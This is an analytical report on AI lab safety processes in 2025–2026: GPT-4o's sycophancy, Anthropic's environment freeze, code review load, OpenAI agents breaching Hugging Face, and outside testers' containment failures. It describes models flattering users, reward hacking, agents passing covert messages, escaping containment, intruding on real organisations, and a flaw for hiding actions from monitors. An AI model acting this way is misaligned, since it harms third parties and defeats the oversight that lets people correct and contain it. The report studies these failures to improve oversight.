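A year later, some of OpenAI's testers rightly suspected a problem with an update to the same model, but their objections did not stop the launch. The update, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update got through review.

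OpenAI first tested the model offline on fixed sets of questions. Experienced staff then talked to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. Finally, an A/B test compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the update with those of people using the existing version.

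The offline tests of OpenAI's update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results over the testers' unease and launched the update.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that it had made a mistake. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about a day.

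Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, which OpenAI believes probably made it more sycophantic. The A/B test counted the same kind of rating, which was a reason to distrust it, since a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. The testers' unease was a different kind of evidence and so deserved more weight than another favourable rating.

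OpenAI then made hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems grounds for blocking a launch. It promised to act on indirect measurements or testers' judgement even when A/B results looked good, and started adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. But the post does not specify who may invoke the new grounds or how many testers must agree, so leaders could still overrule a worried tester. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with its promise to block launches over behaviour.

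OpenAI does not say how often the testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out well. An objection is weaker evidence of a problem if testers raise one about nearly every update, though this is easy to overlook in hindsight.

### Anthropic freezes its training environments

In early 2026, Anthropic's reviewers had more suspected faults in reinforcement learning environments than they could deal with. These environments are the tasks and scoring rules that a model trains on. A badly made one can teach a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a program awards points for a long list of sources, the model may learn to invent them.

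Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an early warning in February, when staff training a model called Mythos Preview noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model also added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training and changed the training environments.

By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide how it reaches its decisions.

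In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It required environments and rewards to meet an agreed specification, rebuilt its review process and asked environment owners to test and repair their environments. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reasons including reward hacking and broken tasks. Each repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

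The freeze gave reviewers time by stopping the flow of new work, which seems more realistic than asking them to judge faster. It also put the burden of proof on the owners, because a flagged environment stayed out of training until somebody fixed it. Still, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, so flawed environments remained in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, but has not said how many mistakes it found.

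To learn what these flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that its monitors or reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its assigned environment and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of the company's released models, did not misbehave to the same degree. An ordinary training run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones, so the experiment was an extreme case and can't show how much harm comes from wrongly dismissing one flag. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws may have contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July.

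### When to dismiss a flag

A stricter rule for dismissing flags removes more faults but also delays more sound environments. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, 100 of them flawed, and its monitor flags 80 of the flawed ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Reviewers then receive 170 flags.

| Result | One reviewer may dismiss a flag after a quick look | Two reviewers must first try to reproduce the fault |
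|---|---|---|
| Flawed environments wrongly dismissed | 20 | 4 |
| Flawed environments still in training, including 20 the monitor missed | 40 | 24 |
| Sound environments held back | 10 | 30 |
| Reviewing time | 170 hours | 680 hours |

The stricter rule keeps 16 more flawed environments out of training but also delays 20 more sound ones. Ignoring reviewing time, it is worth adopting if letting a flawed environment into training does more than 1.25 times as much harm as delaying a sound one.

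A reviewer can apply the same reasoning to a single flag. Let p be the probability that the environment is flawed, M the loss from missing a fault and D the loss from delaying a sound environment. Dismissing the flag has an expected loss of pM, and upholding it has an expected loss of (1 − p)D. The reviewer should therefore dismiss it only if p is below D / (D + M). If missing a fault is 19 times as harmful as delaying a sound environment, the limit is 5%.

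In this example, a new flag is correct 80 times out of 170, or 47% of the time. To lower that probability to 5%, the reviewer needs evidence about 17 times as likely to turn up in a sound environment as in a flawed one. A quick look that finds nothing wrong is rarely evidence that strong.

A shortage of reviewing time can undermine the stricter rule. If 170 flags arrive every week, a team with 200 hours can clear them all with quick looks but only 50 under the stricter rule. The queue then grows, delays cost more, and pressure builds to return to quick dismissals. The developer has to hire reviewers, make fewer environments or improve the monitor so that it raises fewer false alarms.

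Anthropic expects that working more closely with environment owners will make its flags more accurate. The owners know their tasks best, but they also have an interest in getting those tasks back into training, so someone else should make the final decision. Reviewing the flags, however carefully, also won't uncover the 20 faults that the monitor missed.

### Code review when output doubles

Reviewers can also fall behind in ordinary software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which someone else normally reviews before it is merged.

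The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this rise to the AI tools, which in their main estimate increased pull requests by 46%. The company's total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the increase and 68% by the end, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled most of the extra work by approving more changes without comment.

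Yet the usual measures of quality barely moved. The merge rate (the share of pull requests that entered the shared code) fell from 91% to 85%. The revert rate (the share that reversed an earlier change) fell slightly.

A flat merge rate is weak evidence about the quality of review. It could mean that the code was as good as before and reviewers were equally strict, or that the code got worse and reviewers became more lenient. The revert rate, which measures how often developers undo merged changes, is more informative. If lenient reviewers had let through many changes that quickly broke something, reverts should have become more common. He and colleagues therefore see the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they add that it would miss undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain.

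Developers also have to notice a fault before they can reverse it, and they may notice fewer faults when fewer people read the code. Some safety faults cause no visible problem. If a change let the hospital's agent read pharmacy records, the agent would still reschedule appointments as usual, and nobody would have an obvious reason to reverse the change.

The overall fall in human review at the company probably had more to do with its decisions about automation and the number of changes than with reviewers ignoring AI-written code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, and took about 20% longer to merge once that review had begun.

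The evidence from open-source software is mixed. In projects run by AI developers and similar organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed changes with traces of AI less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, although they probably knew less about what a change might break.

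He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to set targets for how thoroughly people review the rest. The hospital could let an automated tool approve a new colour for the booking screen but require a person to examine any change to the agent's permissions and record what they checked. The hospital also needs to protect the reviewer's four hours, because a two-day deadline helps little if 20 other changes are due at the same time.

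### Robinson's case against iterative deployment

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, thinks the company's safety problem goes deeper than specific rules. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an October essay for The Atlantic, he criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted from TechCrunch in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and he thought the failures were getting bigger as systems became more capable.

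Robinson accepts that the approach worked well for chatbots. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he says agents need far more redundancy because they take actions in the world. An aircraft mechanic who has slept badly may tick the wrong box, but other checks should prevent a crash. According to CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, Robinson says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or running a nuclear reactor. He wants AI companies to rely more on such expertise. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before companies build much more capable ones (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

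OpenAI argues for iterative deployment in the 2025 post that Brundage criticised. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the post at length. OpenAI once expected AI to become transformative in a sudden leap, and it withheld GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also argues that gradual releases give society time to adapt.

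The sycophancy case partly supports OpenAI's policy of learning from releases. Within days, ordinary use exposed a fault that internal tests had missed, and OpenAI could quickly restore the old model. But not every fault is so visible to users, and withdrawing an agent doesn't repair the damage it has already done to another organisation's systems. The policy also doesn't cover harm during testing, such as the Hugging Face breach.

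Robinson's comparison with aviation and nuclear power also has problems. Both industries learned much of their caution from disasters, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out, so they too went through a long period of trial and error. Redundant checks help only when they can fail separately, and in the Nimrod case they failed together. Two automated code reviewers built on the same model might miss the same fault.

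Robinson saw many launches from inside, though he was not a programmer. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his role as explaining the technical teams' work to outsiders. He therefore had a good view of how the company handled safety evidence, but has less authority on how to fix a particular safeguard. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did both in September, but only after serious incidents, which is close to the pattern Robinson describes.

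### Blocking power and professional judgement

Formal power to block would have helped most in April 2025, when the testers were right and OpenAI's leaders preferred other evidence. It is less useful when reviewers are overloaded or mistaken. Engineers at the software company could already withhold approval, but they approved many changes without comment. Anthropic's reviewers had the authority to uphold correct flags but sometimes dismissed them.

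An absolute veto could also discourage people from speaking up. A tester who knows that calling a model "slightly off" will cancel its launch may keep mild doubts private, and managers may start choosing testers who rarely have doubts. OpenAI's rule that its Safety Advisory Group may not "filibuster" presumably reflects a similar worry about giving one group too much power.

A temporary hold seems a better way to use judgement that people can't yet put into numbers. For example, any of five named testers could delay an update for three days without having to provide evidence. They could use the time to test their concern, perhaps by giving the old and new versions the same bad business plan and comparing how much they praise it. If the test found nothing, a named executive could answer any remaining objection in writing and then release the update. Such a hold would have delayed OpenAI's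 faulty April 2025 update by three days, while launching and withdrawing it took about five.

If the logs show a specific breach, such as the hospital's agent opening a pharmacy record, the reviewer should be able to block the change until the team fixes the problem, regardless of what patients think of the booking service. The hospital should also check how often reviewers use this power. A reviewer who has approved 400 changes in a row may work with an excellent team, or may not have had time to read the changes.

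## The warnings OpenAI did not act on before the July 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times since late May, and each time the tests continued or soon restarted.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, is the main source on these warnings. It describes in some detail what staff saw and did, but includes much less about who had the authority to stop the tests.

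### From the first sighting to the restart

The agents were supposed to work separately. In mid-May, some of them began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant for downloading software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service this way, and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. The report does not identify the team or state whom it told or whether it could suspend a training run. The leaders who handled the next incident apparently never learned what the team had seen.

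Training continued in the meantime, which may have made the later breach more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the report, says that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach. Stopping in May might therefore have changed the model's behaviour, as well as closing its route to the internet.

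On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found the message board and saw that the agents were using the package service to move through the network. The on-call staff still "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required."

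The word "advised" leaves it unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves or were advising someone who could. The report gives no reason for the advice. The on-call staff may have thought the test was working normally, since a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. But the agents were meant to attack the targets in the test, not OpenAI's network.

The agents' heavy use of the package service knocked it offline late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders opened a security incident and found that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By early 6 July they were running a rebuilt version with the known weaknesses blocked.

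Responders dealt with the compromised server quickly but lost track of the wider problem. The report says the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time," but responders had found the board eight days earlier. Either the June finding never reached those leaders, or it reached them without an explanation of why it mattered. The report does not establish whether the same people worked on both alerts.

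Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. Three attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, so anyone who looked at the results that day could have thought the repair had worked. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

The report does not say who approved the restart or what conditions they set. The repairs addressed the known ways the agents had gained control, but not why they kept trying. A better restart rule would have required separate assessments of the server and the agents' behaviour, each by people qualified to make it.

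### How OpenAI found out

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible until a week after the breach.

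On 19 July, a new alert flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts. The next day, OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to the Hugging Face breach and told Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and then blocked the test. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its involvement on 21 July, saying that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the earlier warnings in that first statement.

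Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that by then the agents had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials belonging to its cybersecurity monitoring tool. By waiting, OpenAI had therefore put at risk one of the systems it relied on for warnings.

OpenAI took several more days to stop everything connected with the model. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving its family of research models, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too. An order to stop a model is hard to carry out without a complete list of where it is running.

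### Why the tests continued

OpenAI may have had no threshold for this kind of behaviour. The technical report gives some support for this, saying that agents' actions don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. OpenAI is now writing triggers for unauthorised coordination between agents, which suggests that its old rules did not clearly cover such coordination.

The threshold in the Preparedness Framework would have been little help to an on-call engineer, because it concerned what a model could do and its meaning was open to argument. One expert told Fortune (2026) in July that the agents had met the Critical standard on a plain reading, but Fortune also noted that the wording was vague enough to dispute.

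OpenAI had rules against what the agents were doing. In its own summary, it calls the internet access seen in May "disallowed". The monitoring tool raised an alert in June, and staff opened a formal security incident in July. But OpenAI seems to have lacked a rule requiring staff to stop a run when its agents break out of their restrictions.

There is better evidence that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole problem. Security staff could repair the server and revoke credentials, but working out why the agents were cooperating required people who study model behaviour. OpenAI concedes in its summary that when the tests restarted, nobody yet understood what the message board meant for containment or alignment. In the report, the company promises clearer ownership and says such incidents may need alignment, safety, security and post-training specialists.

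The evidence shows only that several groups had part of the information and that none of them clearly had the job of deciding what it meant. It does not prove that rivalry or poor communication between two departments caused the failure. The team that noticed the problem in May could have belonged to either department, and the June responders knew that AI agents were behind the activity.

Concern about expense and delay is another possible explanation, though no document shows that it influenced the June advice. Stopping one evaluation would have caused little disruption compared with what followed. Besides the August training pause, OpenAI left many research jobs waiting for stronger security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". The expense and delays might make a company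 hesitate to stop its main training runs, but they don't explain why the on-call staff let a single test continue.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning, did not run on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI attributes this gap to its earlier focus on internal coding work. Monitoring uses computing power, so cost may also have influenced OpenAI's earlier decision about what to monitor.

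The evidence therefore best supports the explanation that ownership was unclear and that the lack of a rule on when to stop made this worse. To conclude more, outsiders would need the June responders' messages, the reasons for their advice and the name or role of whoever approved the restart, none of which the report includes.

Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI did not end the test and pause training once it discovered the message board. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined the agents' behaviour, could not answer this because OpenAI limited their review to events from 7 to 13 July. The warnings came earlier, in May, June and early July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

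OpenAI also accepts slightly more blame in its summary than in its technical report. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas the summary says that they "should have". The summary's wording is better, at least for 27 June, when responders had already confirmed that the agents were moving through the network.

### The redesigned response

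OpenAI announced some of its new monitoring on 18 August and described the wider response plan on 26 August. According to Fortune (2026), it told reporters that the August safeguards were not specifically a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, although the breach had made the work more urgent. The last column below is a judgement about what each change might have done.

| Part of the response | OpenAI's plan | Possible effect in June and July |
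|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Define which behaviours staff must escalate and the response at each level of severity | Staff would have had to escalate the message board in May |
| Responders | Specify which security, safety and other teams must take part | A specialist in model behaviour would have seen the 27 June findings |
| Decision rights | Clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Someone identifiable would have had to approve the 7 July restart |
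| Notification | Aim to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding concerning activity | Several teams would have learned of the problem at once |
| Pause rule | Expect staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | The test would probably have stopped on 27 June |

Much of this was unfinished when OpenAI published it. The company said it was "developing" the severity triggers and that it "will" identify the responders more specifically. For training runs, it planned separate thresholds for immediate containment, a fix during the run and a fix before the next run. Separate thresholds are useful because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut inside its own task doesn't need the same response as one that enters another company's systems.

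The pause rule puts the burden of proof on those who want the activity to continue. Under it, the June responders could not have used their uncertainty about what the agents were doing as a reason to keep the test running. They would have had to show that the alert was false, and their own investigation had found that it was real.

But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI describes it as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, whereas the 27 June alert came from a separate cybersecurity tool. OpenAI plans to include security signals in its severity triggers, so the rule would cover such alerts if staff rate them as severe enough.

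It is also unclear who decides if the responders disagree. The report expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity, and lets people who are paged end an experiment. The invented hospital's rule is simpler, because the duty responder may suspend the agent without asking anyone. OpenAI could let any one of the three teams pause the activity but require a named executive to approve the restart.

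OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied, after using hindsight to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The June alert also showed that a page alone would not have been enough.

### The price of false alarms

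A rule of "pause unless you can prove the alert is false" will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose a developer monitors 20,000 runs a week, four of which involve serious misbehaviour. Its monitor catches all four but also wrongly flags one in every 500 of the others, about 40 false alarms a week.

Responders then receive 44 severe alerts a week, of which only four (9%) are real. Even if they can clear 30 of the 40 false alarms within 30 minutes, the other ten lead to unnecessary six-hour pauses, which add up to 60 hours of lost work a week. The developer may accept that to stop four serious incidents, but its research managers will notice the lost time.

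Automated screening can reduce false alarms. According to CPO Magazine, automated investigators at OpenAI examine flagged activity before a person does. In the example, a filter that removed 80% of false alarms would cut the unnecessary pauses from ten to two. If it also dismissed one real alert in 20, the developer would miss a serious incident about once every five weeks.

This filtering comes on top of the computing cost of the monitoring, which OpenAI made mandatory for its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

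A responder who has interrupted ten harmless runs in a week will probably feel some pressure to declare the next alert false. Giving responders more time would help them avoid mistakes, but would also let a real incident continue for longer. It would be better to make pauses less disruptive, for example by saving a run's progress and stopping only the affected job, so that responders don't risk losing a week's work whenever they pause a run because they are unsure.

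### The response on 20 September

A real incident tested the new process less than a month after OpenAI described it. On 20 September, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the following times from OpenAI's report on the incident.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the alert |
|---|---|---|
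| 09:50 | The agent receives a reply from outside | –12 |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises an alert at the highest priority | 0 |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert | 3 |
| 12:34 | The run stops | 152 |

The notification worked well. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) puts the delay before the alert at 15 minutes, not 12, but both figures meet the 30-minute target. A person then responded almost immediately, a clear improvement on July, when OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

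The pause did not work. Under the August rule, staff should have stopped the run by 10:32 unless they had shown that the alert was false. The run continued for about two hours after that.

An automatic shutdown should have ended the run without anyone having to decide, but it failed, as the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) adds that the failure led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. Staff eventually stopped the run manually.

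People who expect a system to stop every dangerous run may understandably take a run that is still going as a sign that it isn't dangerous. The automatic control should have helped people decide, but its failure seems to have made the decision harder. A simple fallback would be for whoever acknowledges a top-priority alert to check immediately whether the run has stopped and, if it hasn't, to stop it by hand.

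Business Standard reports that OpenAI had also assumed, in its safety case for the run, that the agent had no route to the live internet and that the monitors would catch it if it found one. The first assumption was false, and the second held for this alert but not for some earlier ones.

When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitors had rated some of them less severely than the company expected. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, OpenAI sometimes concluded that the agent had not reached the outside world, even though it had already sent requests to outside services.

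That mistake could defeat the pause rule, because responders would believe they had disproved the alert. The hospital avoids it by making any attempt trigger the pause, even if it fails. OpenAI revised its response procedures after the September incident, abandoned the model involved and added two independent layers of blocking.

### The pause and what OpenAI disclosed afterwards

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted more decisively than it had in July, when it restarted its cybersecurity tests after repairing one server. It paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and this time it looked for other routes out before resuming.

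OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defences during the pause. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found several ways out of their restricted environments and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training on 1 October. It found no easy route to the internet that agents could also hide from its monitors.

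That is reassuring about the routes OpenAI tested, but a response triggered by an alert works only if the monitor detects the activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood, in a separate pilot review, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

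OpenAI's central control for stopping research workloads should help with the failure of 20 September. It acts within a minute of an instruction, but most of the delay that day came before anyone gave one. OpenAI could check whether staff now respond faster by running an unannounced, timed drill with the automatic shutdown switched off.

OpenAI has also been slow to tell outsiders about some incidents. Mediafax reports that an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. By late October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Whether or not the law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, there needs to be a deadline for notifying affected organisations, because they may have to change passwords or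 repair damage.

All these procedures depend on staff being willing to raise concerns. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they called the stated reasons a pretext and warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

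Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its remaining staff may now be less sure what they can safely discuss with outside researchers. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by stating in its response plan which outside reviewers staff may contact and what they may share.

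## Model tests run by outside organisations, April–September 2026

Two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It found that some had, during cybersecurity tests in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several large developers. Anthropic and Irregular shared responsibility for containing the models, and neither had noticed that the containment was missing.

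### What an outside tester takes on

Developers hire outside testers partly because their own staff can't think of every scenario. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that outsiders can assess a model independently.

For cybersecurity tests, developers often switch off some of the safeguards they put on public products, such as classifiers that block prohibited requests and outputs. If the classifiers stayed on, an attack might fail only because they blocked it, and the tester would learn little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. The models in Irregular's tests still had their safety training.

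When the classifiers are off, much more depends on the test environment, which the tester often builds. Cyber tests are also unusually likely to cause problems, as Anthropic explained in its August post, because they reward a model for persistently working around obstacles and testers run them many thousands of times.

The developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to remove, while the tester builds the environment and runs the test. Other duties can easily go unassigned. Somebody has to check that the environment matches what the model has been told, decide whether the model may use the internet, watch the runs, stop them if necessary and warn anyone affected. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it handled nearly all of these duties with its testers, which suggests its earlier arrangements had gaps.

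OpenAI's list also included credential handling. METR (2026), one of the groups that reviewed the Hugging Face breach, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March. The key gave access only to public models, but a key to a model without its usual safeguards would be worth much more to a thief.

### Anthropic's search through 141,006 runs

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But Irregular's environment was connected to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection.

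Anthropic started its review on Thursday 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. It confirmed the three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had detected anything. Anthropic sent the notices quickly by the standards of that summer, but an organisation whose passwords have leaked would rather be told on the day the incident is confirmed than three days later.

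The review covered 141,006 runs and found six that were involved, four of them affecting the same organisation. That is roughly one run in 23,500, so a small random sample would almost certainly have missed all six. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The rate is a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves when it has an open connection, because the total includes every run in which Claude *could* have obtained one.

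This first count was too low. In August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, it found a set that its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. This earliest case had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

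Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September it thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless. It regretted basing such strong claims on the models' written reasoning.

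### Irregular's account

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, Irregular says that it unintentionally left internet access on, and that a fictional company in one scenario shared its name with a real website. Its staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one. The problem occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made it hard to spot. Customers also typically expected results within 48 to 72 hours.

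Irregular traces the whole issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The incidents could still share a cause if the scenarios ran on the same badly configured system. Irregular's post doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that the post gave no dates, no named owners for the repairs and no criteria for outsiders to check them against, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. This seems fair, though Irregular promises a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions and agreeing them with the customer. An agreed document could have exposed the misunderstanding with Anthropic before any test began.

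### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. OpenAI's models had also been told they had no internet access, and one of them broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's.

Meta also disclosed a breach in early August. An Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already described, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026). Meta said its model had not escaped a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack.

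Google took longer to disclose its incidents. Its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, and Irregular says it informed the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google said that it had made sure the companies knew and that the model had stopped in all three cases.

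*Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because, in its view, its safety checks had worked as intended. That view is too generous. It's good that the model stopped, but it had already entered three companies' systems, and the isolation that should have prevented this had failed. Irregular said in August that it was publishing after "all relevant customers" had commented, but Google's case did not become public for another five weeks.

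One company's environment had exposed four developers to the same fault, and the others seem to have learned of it through one developer's review. A contract that requires notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own test would not guarantee that they were told. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of AI tests, proposes that testers notify every customer whose runs passed through a faulty environment, and that customers have the right to ask which of their past runs were affected. To answer, the tester would need a dated record of the environment version, network access, targets and safeguards for each run.

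### When the open connection was deliberate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

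Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. That rate, about one in five, is far higher than Irregular's one in 10,000, but the two figures measure different things. AISI left internet access open in every run, some of its prompts wrongly led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution, and some agents built on what other agents had left behind.

In Irregular's tests, the environment differed from what the customer had decided, so comparing the two would have revealed the error. The same check would not have caught the problem at AISI, where the environment's connection matched a decision that had gone out of date. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

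A wrong configuration calls for inspection before the test, whereas a wrongly judged permission needs a named owner and an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify it again for each new model. AISI now plans to require staff to justify internet access.

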